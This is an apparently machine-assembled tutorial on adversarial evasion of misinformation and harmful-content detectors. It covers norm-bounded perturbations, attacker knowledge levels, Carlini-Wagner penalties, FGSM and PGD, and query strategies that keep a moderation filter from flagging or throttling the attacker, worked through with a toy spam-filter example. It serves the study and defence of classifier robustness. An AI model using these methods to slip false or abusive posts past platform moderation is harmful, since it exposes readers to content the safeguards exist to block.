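# Evading misinformation and harmful-content detectors with norm-bounded perturbations

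## What does it mean to evade a content detector?

Online platforms use machine-learning classifiers, called *detectors*, to look for posts that break their rules, such as false health claims, propaganda, abuse and spam. A detector gives each post a score and flags the post when the score passes a threshold. *Evasion* means altering a harmful post so that an already trained detector no longer flags it. The alteration is usually small, because the author wants readers to get the same message. Evasion belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, and much of its mathematics comes from earlier work on spam filters and image recognition.

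### From post to flag

A detector works on numbers, so it first has to convert a post into numbers. The simplest way is to count things. Suppose a baking club's message board has a filter to keep out adverts, which counts the word "free", the exclamation marks and the word "recipe" in each post. An advert with one "free", two exclamation marks and no "recipe" becomes the vector (1, 2, 0). The filter multiplies these counts by the weights 2, 1 and −1.5 and adds the results to get a score of 4. It flags the advert because the score is above the threshold of 3.

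This is a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spam filters of this form and called the distance between score and threshold the gap. Here the gap is 1. If the advertiser mentions a recipe once, the score drops to 2.5 and the advert goes through. In the usual notation, the original input is x = (1, 2, 0), the altered input is x + δ = (1, 2, 1), and the *perturbation* δ is the difference, (0, 0, 1).

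Neural detectors learn during training how to represent text as numbers. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) tests misinformation detectors including a BiLSTM, a network that processes text forwards and backwards. The detector splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 32 numbers, called an *embedding*, for each one. It then condenses the sequence into a single vector of 256 numbers, from which a last layer computes two scores, one for "credible" and one for "not credible". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector flags the text if the probability of "not credible" exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

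Some detectors show users both the score and the flag. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The company's guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to start with the flag and then use the scores for tasks such as sorting posts into queues for human review.

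Large platforms also separate prediction from action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. According to *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook reserves automatic removal for posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". A platform can therefore compare one score with several thresholds. Suppose it deletes posts that score above 0.95 and sends the others that score above 0.6 to a reviewer. If an alteration lowers a post's score from 0.97 to 0.7, the post avoids deletion but goes to a reviewer.

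Reviewing misinformation often takes more steps, because someone has to establish that the claim is false. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* describes moderators who compare a detected post with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already assessed. They send new claims to outside fact-checkers, and the platform may keep the post out of its main feed in the meantime. TikTok may then remove the post. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) is a public record of TikTok removing one post as misinformation in May 2026.

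Content moderation depends heavily on automated detection. For most categories, Meta's technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. That figure excludes harmful posts that nobody found, such as those from a successful evader. Meta is also shifting work from people to AI. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company wants AI to do more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year. People will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

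Meta employees have complained that the company's AI moderation systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. We can't learn much from the complaints or the test figures about how well the systems handle deliberately altered posts.

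### Adversarial examples, from spam to neural networks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The attacker searches for the change that does the most damage rather than making random typos.

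Przybyła and colleagues report an example from BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. The sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and claimed that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. Annotators had labelled it propaganda, and the BiLSTM detector classified it the same way with 94.76% certainty. The attack program BERT-ATTACK tried 26 rewordings and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the detector's classification to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

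Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the propaganda score fell from 0.9476 to 0.4535, only a little below the usual threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would still have flagged the sentence, but it would also have flagged more sentences that aren't propaganda. The loaded phrase about hysteria remains. The logic shifts a bit, since "despite" makes the hysteria an obstacle to the claim and "given" makes it a reason for it. Przybyła and colleagues still count this as a good adversarial example because the meaning changes so little.

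The detector stayed the same throughout. In *poisoning*, by contrast, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or modifying training data, so that the finished model has a fault. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two by stage in its taxonomy of attacks, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. On the baking board, a member could poison the filter by slipping adverts labelled "recipe post" into the archive the club trains it on, or evade it by adding the word "recipe" to an advert once the filter is running.

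Spammers were altering emails to get past filters before there was much theory about it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers beat naive Bayes filters, which add up evidence for and against spam feature by feature. The spammers inserted words typical of ordinary mail and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Each time engineers adapted the filters, spammers found new tricks. The paper models this as a game in which every change to an email carries a penalty for the spammer. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the email past the filter, and makes them only if that penalty is smaller than the gain from getting through.

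Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks, which are more complex than such filters, and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they tested, they found a change that was hard to see.

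Their comparison with random noise shows how much searching for the right direction of change matters. The pictures were handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of around 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in the same year. Researchers are still trying to explain the phenomenon, and recent work includes *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

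Text is harder to attack in one respect, because readers can see when a word has changed and there is no equivalent of imperceptible noise. Attackers therefore make changes that readers will overlook or not mind. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, sort these changes by whether they alter a character, a word or a sentence. They warn, among other things, that a hate-speech filter could let abuse through as acceptable content.

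### How much the attacker knows

How easily an attacker can find such a change depends on what they know about the detector. An attacker with *white-box* access knows its architecture, learned parameters and training data, and can use them to compute how each input number pushes the score up or down. Outsiders rarely have this much access, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against a worst-case adversary.

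With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the detector's response. Each submission is a *query*. The attacker learns much more if the response includes a score. If a rewording lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker knows that it helped, but a detector that returns only its decision would have answered "flagged" both times. *Grey-box* access is anything between black-box access and full knowledge of the model, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

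Przybyła and colleagues argue that grey-box access is the realistic assumption for a platform that keeps its model hidden. Platforms do not usually publish their detectors and probably update them often, which rules out white-box access. But a pure black-box assumption is too strict, since designers of text classifiers tend to build on the same few well-known language models, and an attacker can guess a lot from that. In their experiments, the attacker can make unlimited queries and sees the flag and the score for any text. The attacker also has the training data and a general description of the architecture, but not the weights.

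That version of grey-box is generous to the attacker. Someone who posts on a social network normally learns only whether the post stayed up, not its score, and may hit a submission limit after many near-identical attempts. Attacking a hidden platform is closer to having grey-box knowledge with decision-only feedback, so success rates from the more generous setting are probably higher than an attacker would achieve there.

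Keeping a detector secret still offers only limited protection. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who sees only the decisions of a linear filter with continuous features can evade it efficiently. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, then changes the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second. The feature whose change flips the decision must have a nonzero weight. The attacker can then estimate the other weights and find close to the smallest change that evades the filter, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. According to NIST, current black-box attacks on machine-learning classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

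An attacker can also avoid querying the platform by training a substitute detector and crafting examples that fool it, which sometimes fool the platform's detector too. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial images of digits made for one classifier on another, the second classifier's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

### Why the attack is one-sided

A detector can err by passing a harmful post or by flagging a harmless one, and the evader benefits only from the first error. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the adversary gains when a malicious item passes, loses when the filter catches it, and gets zero from innocent items whatever the filter does.

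Wrongly flagging a harmless post can do damage. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) concerns a video in which one of the charity's fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour". The removal harmed Full Fact and its viewers, but it did not help anyone get a false story past the detector.

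Much work on adversarial examples counts any change in the model's output as a success. But if the detector had wrongly flagged a harmless post, an attack that flips the decision corrects a mistake. Przybyła and colleagues therefore define a separate, targeted attack, which starts only from non-credible items that the detector had correctly flagged.

The evader also needs to preserve the message. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. Meta gives an example in which even a small change removes the harmful message. One image carries a false headline about public health. A second is a screenshot of the first with a menu bar on top, and a third looks almost the same as the first but has two small word changes that make the headline true. A good detector flags the first two and passes the third. Posting the third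 image is not evasion, because its headline is no longer false.

An evader has to alter an item so that the detector doesn't flag it (the *non-detection constraint*) and a reader still takes the original message from it (*message preservation*). The formal attack problem also limits the size of the change to a *budget* ε, which requires a way to measure size.

### Measuring the size of a change

The size of a vector perturbation is usually measured with an L_p norm. These norms can be used to compare, for example, δ = (3, −4), which raises one feature by 3 and lowers another by 4, with δ = (0, 5), which leaves the first feature unchanged and raises the second by 5.

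| Norm | What it measures | (3, −4) | (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries that change | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| L2 | ordinary length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | 5 |

The two perturbations are equally large in L2, but (3, −4) is the larger one in L0 and L1 and the smaller one in L∞. A budget of 4.5 allows (3, −4) under L∞ and forbids it under L2. The choice of norm thus decides what kind of attack is possible. A tight L∞ budget permits slight changes to every feature at once, while a tight L0 budget permits drastic changes, but only to a few features. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm. Lowd and Meek used a weighted version of L1 because some changes hurt a spammer more than others. For example, deleting the product's name from an advert hurts the spammer more than deleting most other words.

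These norms do not apply directly to a string of letters, so one option is to measure the change between embeddings. Suppose a model represents "starts" as (0.8, 0.1) and "begins" as (0.7, 0.2). The difference is (−0.1, 0.1), and its L2 norm is small, about 0.14, because the words mean nearly the same thing. Real embeddings have many more entries, and most points between two words' embeddings correspond to no word, so an attacker who moves an embedding a short distance usually cannot turn the result back into text.

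The other way is to count edits. The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counting characters, "The film starts at nine" is five edits away from "The film begins at nine", and replacing "Despite" with "Given" takes six. Changing "The film starts at nine" to "The film starts at five" takes only two edits, but it moves the stated start time by four hours.

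## What does the attacker have to satisfy, and what does the non-detection constraint do?

An evader starts with a post x that the detector flags and looks for a perturbation δ that meets three conditions. Let s(x) be the detector's score and t its threshold, so that the detector flags x when s(x) is greater than t. The conditions are:

1. The change stays within the budget: ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.
2. The detector does not flag the result: s(x + δ) ≤ t.
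3. A reader still takes the original message from x + δ.

A computer can check whether the perturbation stays within the norm budget and whether the detector flags the post. Nobody has a formula for what a reader takes from a post, so the budget usually has to serve as a mathematical proxy for preserving the message.

### Why a blank post doesn't count

If the attacker only had to avoid being flagged, deleting the whole post would be a perfect attack, since a blank post contains nothing to flag. In Lowd and Meek's cost-based framework, if every message is worth the same to the attacker, every unflagged message is an optimal solution. Their attacker starts with one unflagged message, so it would need no queries to find a solution.

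A small budget rules out a blank post because it is too far from the original. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) justifies the budget in spam filtering on the grounds that a spammer who changes too many words loses the meaning of the message. Only the budget stops the spammer from rewriting the whole email.

The norm is only a rough proxy for how much an edit matters to a viewer. It is too loose when a tiny edit changes the message, as when "nine" becomes "five" in a film's start time. It can also be too strict, because shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one in any L_p norm, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that choosing a different ε doesn't help, because some pictures at a given distance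 from the original look obviously different from it, while others take viewers a long time to tell apart from it.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attack image classifiers using the L0, L2 and L∞ norms and accept that none of these perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person. For misinformation, Przybyła and colleagues see no easy way to decide how many words someone can swap in a news story before it loses credibility, so they require evasion first and measure similarity afterwards.

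Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that most real attackers are limited to small changes. One of their examples is someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector. Viewers put up with cropping or a large border, so the change can be huge in every norm as long as they can still enjoy the fight. Someone spreading a particular false claim can similarly make large changes as long as the claim still comes across. A spammer who will settle for any advert that sells the product has even more freedom, and can write a new one instead of altering a flagged one.

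Researchers impose the small budget mostly to make the problem well defined. A detector that withstands every change within that budget may still fail against a bigger change that readers don't mind.

### Two ways to write the problem

An attack succeeds if it meets all three conditions. To find one, attackers usually turn either the budget or the non-detection constraint into an objective to optimize and keep the other as a constraint.

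In the budgeted form, the attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows:

minimise s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

In the minimum-norm form, the attacker looks for the smallest change that avoids the flag:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to s(x + δ) ≤ t

Biggio and colleagues (2013) use the budgeted form. They argue that a platform can stop a post that barely crosses the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly, so the attacker should aim for the lowest score the budget allows. Lowd and Meek use the minimum-norm form, with a weighted cost in place of the norm, and Szegedy and colleagues used it for images. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write both forms as a single problem with two goals: making the model fail and keeping the change small. Attacks differ in how they trade one goal against the other.

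The two forms give the same answer when the budget equals ε*, the size of the smallest evading change. If the budget is below ε*, the budgeted attack returns a post with a lower score that the detector still flags, while the minimum-norm attack returns a change that is over budget. If the budget is above ε*, the budgeted attack succeeds, but it generally makes a bigger change than necessary and pushes the score well below the threshold.

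When the budget is exactly ε*, it allows the smallest evading change, so the lowest score the attacker can reach is at most t. If the score varies continuously, the lowest score can't be below t. Otherwise the attacker could shrink the change slightly and still evade the detector, and ε* would not be the smallest size. The lowest reachable score is therefore exactly t, and any change that solves one form also solves the other.

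This argument fails when features only take whole numbers. The baking club's first filter gave an advert a score of 4, with a threshold of 3 and weights of 2 for "free", 1 for an exclamation mark and −1.5 for "recipe". Removing one exclamation mark lowers the score to 3, adding one "recipe" lowers it to 2.5, and removing "free" lowers it to 2. Each single edit gets the advert through, so all three solve the minimum-norm problem. With a budget of one edit, only removing "free" solves the budgeted problem, because it lowers the score the most.

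The choice between minimum-norm and budgeted attacks also affects how researchers report results. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks for testing because a single run covers every budget. If the smallest evading changes for five flagged posts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, the attack succeeds on 40% of the posts at a budget of ε = 0.3, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 80% at ε = 1. A tester would have to rerun a budgeted attack for each value. Cinà and colleagues warn that success rates are very sensitive to the choice of ε, so a success rate means little without its budget.

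### A linear detector, worked through

If the detector is linear, both forms have exact solutions. Suppose the baking club installs a new filter with two continuous features. The first measures how much a post sounds like a sales pitch and has a weight of 3. The second measures how much the post is about baking and has a weight of −4. An advert scores 2 above the threshold. A change of (δ₁, δ₂) alters its score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so the advertiser needs this to be −2 or lower.

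The cheapest way to get there depends on the norm:

| Norm | Smallest change | Score drop per unit of budget | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.5) | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| L2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| L∞ | (−0.286, 0.286) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 = 0.286 |

Under L1, the total amount of change counts, so the advertiser does best to change only the feature with the larger weight. Each unit of extra baking talk lowers the score by 4, while each unit less of sales talk lowers it by only 3. Under L∞, only the largest single change counts, so the advertiser can change both features by the same amount without increasing the norm, which lowers the score by 7 per unit. Under L2, the best change is proportional to the weights, which is the direction in which the score falls fastest.

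The numbers 4, 5 and 7 are the *dual norms* of the weight vector w = (3, −4). The dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. For a budget in L_p, it equals ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L∞ are duals of each other and L2 is its own dual.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, implies that a change δ can move the score by at most ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p. To lower the score by 2, the advertiser therefore needs a change of size at least 2/‖w‖_q. The changes in the table are exactly this large, so no smaller change would work. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula, in which the smallest evading change is the gap between score and threshold divided by the dual norm of the weights. It also applies the formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear near the current input and repeating the calculation after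 each step.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses a geometric view of this in its proofs. The set of all changes of size at most r around the post expands as r grows, until it touches the line where the score equals the threshold. For L2 the set is a disc. For L∞ it is a square, which touches the line at a corner, where both features have changed by the same amount. For L1 it is a diamond, whose corners lie where only one feature has changed.

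The same calculation solves the budgeted form. A lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the lowest score within a budget of ε is the original score minus ε × ‖w‖_q. With an L2 budget, the advert's lowest score is therefore 2 − 5ε above the threshold. A budget of 0.3 leaves it 0.5 above, so the filter still flags the advert. A budget of 0.4 brings it exactly to the threshold, and a budget of 0.6 takes it 1 below.

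The norms measure different things, so L∞ attacks aren't necessarily the easiest just because 0.286 is the smallest number in the table. The L∞ solution involves more total change (0.572) than the L1 solution (0.50). The gap alone doesn't determine robustness either. If the club multiplied every weight and the threshold by ten, the advert would score 20 above the threshold instead of 2, but the dual norm would also be ten times larger and the smallest L2 change would still be 0.40.

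An attacker who can choose where to start can evade detection with a smaller perturbation. If the advertiser has another draft that scores only 0.5 above the threshold, the L2 perturbation needed falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

### What happens when the platform lowers the threshold

If the club lowers the threshold by 0.5, the advert scores 2.5 above it, and the smallest L2 change that evades detection rises from 0.40 to 2.5/5 = 0.50. The smallest L∞ change rises to 0.357 and the smallest L1 change to 0.625, so the attacker needs a 25% larger change in each norm. Lowering a linear detector's threshold by some amount increases the smallest evading change by that amount divided by the dual norm of its weights, and the increase is the same for every post the detector already flagged.

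Lowering the threshold by 0.5 also makes the club's filter flag more honest posts. It now flags those that scored exactly on the old threshold or less than 0.5 below it. Suppose members write 1,000 honest posts a month, of which 10 score above the old threshold and another 40 fall in this band. The filter then wrongly flags 50 honest posts a month instead of 10. The size of the increase depends on how many honest posts have scores close to the threshold.

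In the extreme case, the club could set the threshold so low that the filter flags everything, which would block every advert along with everything else. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives such constant classifiers as an example of robustness without accuracy. The paper also shows that if the average inputs of two classes are close together, any linear classifier that makes few errors can be fooled by small changes. This may well matter for misinformation, since people who write false news stories try to make them look like real ones.

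The attacker can also plan for a lower threshold by changing the advert more than the current one requires. If the advertiser brings the score to 0.5 below the original threshold, the L2 size of the change is (2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.50. The advert then still passes if the club lowers the threshold by 0.5. This extra 0.5 is a *safety margin*, usually written κ. In the linear case, adding a margin increases the required change by the same amount as an equal drop in the threshold.

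### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Most modern detectors aren't linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution step by step. The non-detection constraint makes this search difficult because most small changes leave the detector's flag unchanged, so the attacker can't use the flag to tell which direction to move in.

Carlini and Wagner's solution is to drop the constraint and add a penalty to the goal. For a detector with one score and one threshold, their version becomes:

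minimise ‖δ‖_p + c × h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(s(x′) − t, −κ)

The function h is called a *hinge* because it slopes and then goes flat. While the detector flags the post, h is positive and falls as the score falls, so lowering the score improves the objective even before the flag changes. Once the score is κ below the threshold, h stops falling, and the attacker can improve the objective further only by making the change smaller. The constant c sets how much evasion matters relative to the size of the change.

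*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) writes the hinge as max(s(x′) − t + κ, 0), which is zero exactly when the post meets the safety margin. This equals max(s(x′) − t, −κ) plus the constant κ, so both forms lead to the same solution.

In the linear example, c determines whether the search changes the advert at all. Each unit of L2 change in the best direction lowers the advert's score by 5. With no safety margin, the objective for a change of size r is r + c(2 − 5r) until the advert reaches the threshold, and just r after that. If c is less than 0.2, the objective is smallest at r = 0, so the search leaves the advert unchanged. If c is more than 0.2, it is smallest at r = 0.4, which is the minimum-norm solution, or at r = 0.6 with a margin of κ = 1.

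For a neural network, the attacker doesn't know which value of the weight c will work. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes how penalty methods generally repeat the search with increasing weights until the solution meets the constraint. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In a test on handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

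They also compared seven penalty functions and found that the score used in the penalty matters a lot. One function measured how far the probability of the attacker's chosen label fell short of 0.5. Another was a hinge on the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. When they chose the hardest wrong label for each digit, the attack always succeeded with the logit version, but with the probability version it succeeded in only 24% to 35% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range.

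When a network is very confident, a small change to the picture hardly moves the probability, so the attacker needs an enormous c to get the search going, about a million on average for this function. Once the probability starts to move, that c is far too large, and the search favours evasion over keeping the change small. Logits change much more evenly between the original picture and the adversarial one. An attacker who sees only a probability can convert it back into a difference of logits if the detector reports enough decimal places.

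*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with a safety margin of κ = 0, any slight further change to the input may restore the original classification. A platform that compresses uploaded pictures might undo such an attack by accident. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks and propose high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack on one network also works on another.

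### Seeing the flag or seeing the score

Requiring that the detector not flag a post is equivalent to requiring that the post's score be at most t. Writing the constraint in terms of the score also lets the attacker make it stricter, by requiring a score of at most t − κ. The attacker must then choose which threshold to use. If a platform deletes posts above one threshold and sends posts above a lower one to human review, an attacker who wants to avoid both must use the lower threshold.

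The bigger difference is how much the attacker learns from each query. Suppose the advertiser knows the baking filter's threshold and that the filter is linear, but doesn't know the weights. If the filter returns scores, three queries are enough to find them. The original advert scores 2 above the threshold. Raising the first feature by 0.1 takes it to 2.3 above, and raising the second by 0.1 instead takes it to 1.6 above. The weights must therefore be 3 and −4, and the advertiser can calculate the smallest evading change. If the filter returns only the flag, all three queries return "flagged", and the advertiser learns almost nothing.

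An attacker can't work out a neural detector's whole function from a few queries, but scores still help. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the basic method: try a new version, keep it if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Many small improvements can add up to an evasion. The method doesn't work if the detector returns only yes or no, because that response stays the same until the post crosses the threshold.

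Attackers who see only the flag therefore tend to start with an input that the detector passes and move it towards the flagged original, staying just on the unflagged side of the boundary. It is easy to find a boundary crossing along the line between the two posts. If they are a distance of 1 apart, seven queries that each halve the remaining interval locate a crossing to within 0.01. But there are many other possible directions, and the boundary point nearest the original may lie in one that the attacker hasn't tried.

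The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), works this way on images. It found changes about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model, but needed many more steps. According to *BO-DBA* (2021), it took millions of queries, while GenAttack, a score-based attack from the same period, needed only 1.3% as many. Later attacks of both kinds are more efficient, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. For text, *SEP-Attack* (2026) says that query-based attacks often succeed but still need more queries than an attacker can easily make.

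Hiding the score does not make a detector safe. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's result from linear filters to any detector for which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers from such a detector can find an evading input that requires close to the smallest change that works, without reconstructing the whole boundary. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. Neural detectors generally don't have a convex set on either side, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them.

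On a real platform, the number of flagged queries may matter more than the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a flagged query to a harmful-content filter can lead to throttling or a suspended account. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), about half the queries in existing flag-only attacks are flagged. An efficient search would produce this rate, because a yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely.

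Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, but some of these need significantly more queries. *Rewriting the Budget* reports that such stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. An attacker who triggers fewer flags this way could easily hit a submission limit instead.

### Not detected by whom?

In the non-detection constraint, "undetected" means that the content detector does not flag the item, though the word can have other meanings in this literature. The detector may be unable to tell whether someone has altered the text.

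In work on tamper detectors, "detecting" means recognising that someone has altered an input, whatever its content. The subtitle of *Feature Squeezing* (2017), "Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks", uses the word in this sense. If a platform runs a tamper detector alongside its content detector, the attacker has to evade both, and a change that evades one may trigger the other.

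In papers on image classifiers, non-detection often means that a person can't see the change. Carlini and Wagner, for example, write that a change can be so small as to be "undetectable", meaning undetectable to the human eye. For text, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) requires a rewritten claim to fool the misinformation detector, keep the original's core meaning and read naturally, without obvious signs of manipulation that might alert readers.

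An attack can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If the baking advertiser writes "fr3e cupc4kes", a filter that counts the word "free" will miss it, and readers will still understand the offer. But readers can see that the spelling is odd, and a tamper detector that checks for digits inside words would catch it. Viewers don't notice faint noise on a picture, but a tamper detector might.

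To preserve the message, the attacker only needs readers to understand it, even if they notice the change. Whether the attacker also needs to hide the change depends on what the readers want. Gilmer and colleagues describe the boxing fans as colluding with the streamer, so obvious changes do no harm. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and didn't find a convincing example. Misinformation probably falls between these two cases. A bargain hunter may not care how "free" is spelled in an advert, but a reader who notices strange spelling in a news story has a reason to doubt it.

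## How are perturbations found when the detector reads continuous features?

When features can change by any amount, an attacker with white-box access can compute the detector's *gradient* to see which small changes lower the score. The gradient, written ∇s(x), is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the score rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay the same. To evade the detector, the attacker moves the features against the gradient.

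### A single step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest attack of this kind, the *fast gradient sign method*. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient once and then change every feature by the whole L∞ budget. To lower a detector's score, the attacker decreases the features with a positive slope and increases those with a negative one:

δ = −ε × sign(∇s(x))

For the baking club's linear filter, the gradient equals the weights, (3, −4), at every point. The advert scores 2 above the threshold. With a budget of 0.30, the step is (−0.30, 0.30), which lowers the score by 0.9 through the first feature and 1.2 through the second, or 2.1 in total. The advert ends up 0.1 below the threshold and gets through. With a budget of 0.25, which is less than the smallest evading change of 0.286, a step in the same direction lowers the score by only 1.75, and the filter still flags the advert.

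The step moves the score further as the number of features grows. If a linear detector has n features whose weights have an average size of m, the step moves the score by ε × m × n. If m is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 with 10 features and by 10 with 10,000 features, although no feature changes by more than 0.01.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is why neural networks have adversarial examples. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the best possible step against a linear model also causes many errors in a network. In one test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a single step with ε = 0.25. A neural network that read all ten digits misread 89.4% of the altered pictures. Changes of up to a quarter of the range from black to white were visible, but people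 could still read the digits.

### Many small steps

The slope of a neural detector's score changes as the input moves, so one long step can overshoot. Suppose that changing a single feature by δ puts a post's score 0.3 − 4δ + 10δ² above the threshold, and that the budget is 0.4. The slope at the start is −4, so the single-step attack raises the feature by the full 0.4, which brings the score back to 0.3 above the threshold. An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope each time finds slopes of −4, −2 and 0, and stops at δ = 0.2, where the score is 0.1 below the threshold.

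*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats small steps in this way. After each step, it checks whether the total perturbation is still within the budget and, if not, moves it back to the nearest perturbation that is. This correction is the *projection*. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the step and the projection for several norms. Adapted to lowering a score, with a step size of α, they are:

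| Norm | Step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | δ − α × sign(∇s(x + δ)) | clip each entry to between −ε and ε |
| L2 | δ − α × ∇s(x + δ) / ‖∇s(x + δ)‖₂ | multiply δ by ε / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂) |

In an attack on the baking filter with an L∞ budget of 0.30 and steps of 0.2, the first step perturbs the features by (−0.2, 0.2), which leaves the advert 0.6 above the threshold. The second step brings the total perturbation to (−0.4, 0.4), which is over budget, so the projection clips it to (−0.3, 0.3).

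With an L2 budget of 0.40 and steps of 0.25, the first step gives (−0.15, 0.20). The second gives (−0.30, 0.40), which has length 0.50 and exceeds the budget. The projection scales it by 0.40/0.50 to (−0.24, 0.32), which is the smallest L2 change that brings the advert's score down to the threshold.

Unlike rescaling, clipping can change the direction of a perturbation. If δ is (−0.50, 0.10) and the budget is 0.30, clipping shrinks only the first entry and gives (−0.30, 0.10). Rescaling shrinks both entries by the same factor and gives about (−0.29, 0.06).

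PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, even though a stronger perturbation exists further away. Attackers therefore run it several times from random starting points within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at very different perturbations that were all about equally damaging. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but they couldn't rule out a few isolated, far more damaging perturbations that gradients don't lead to.

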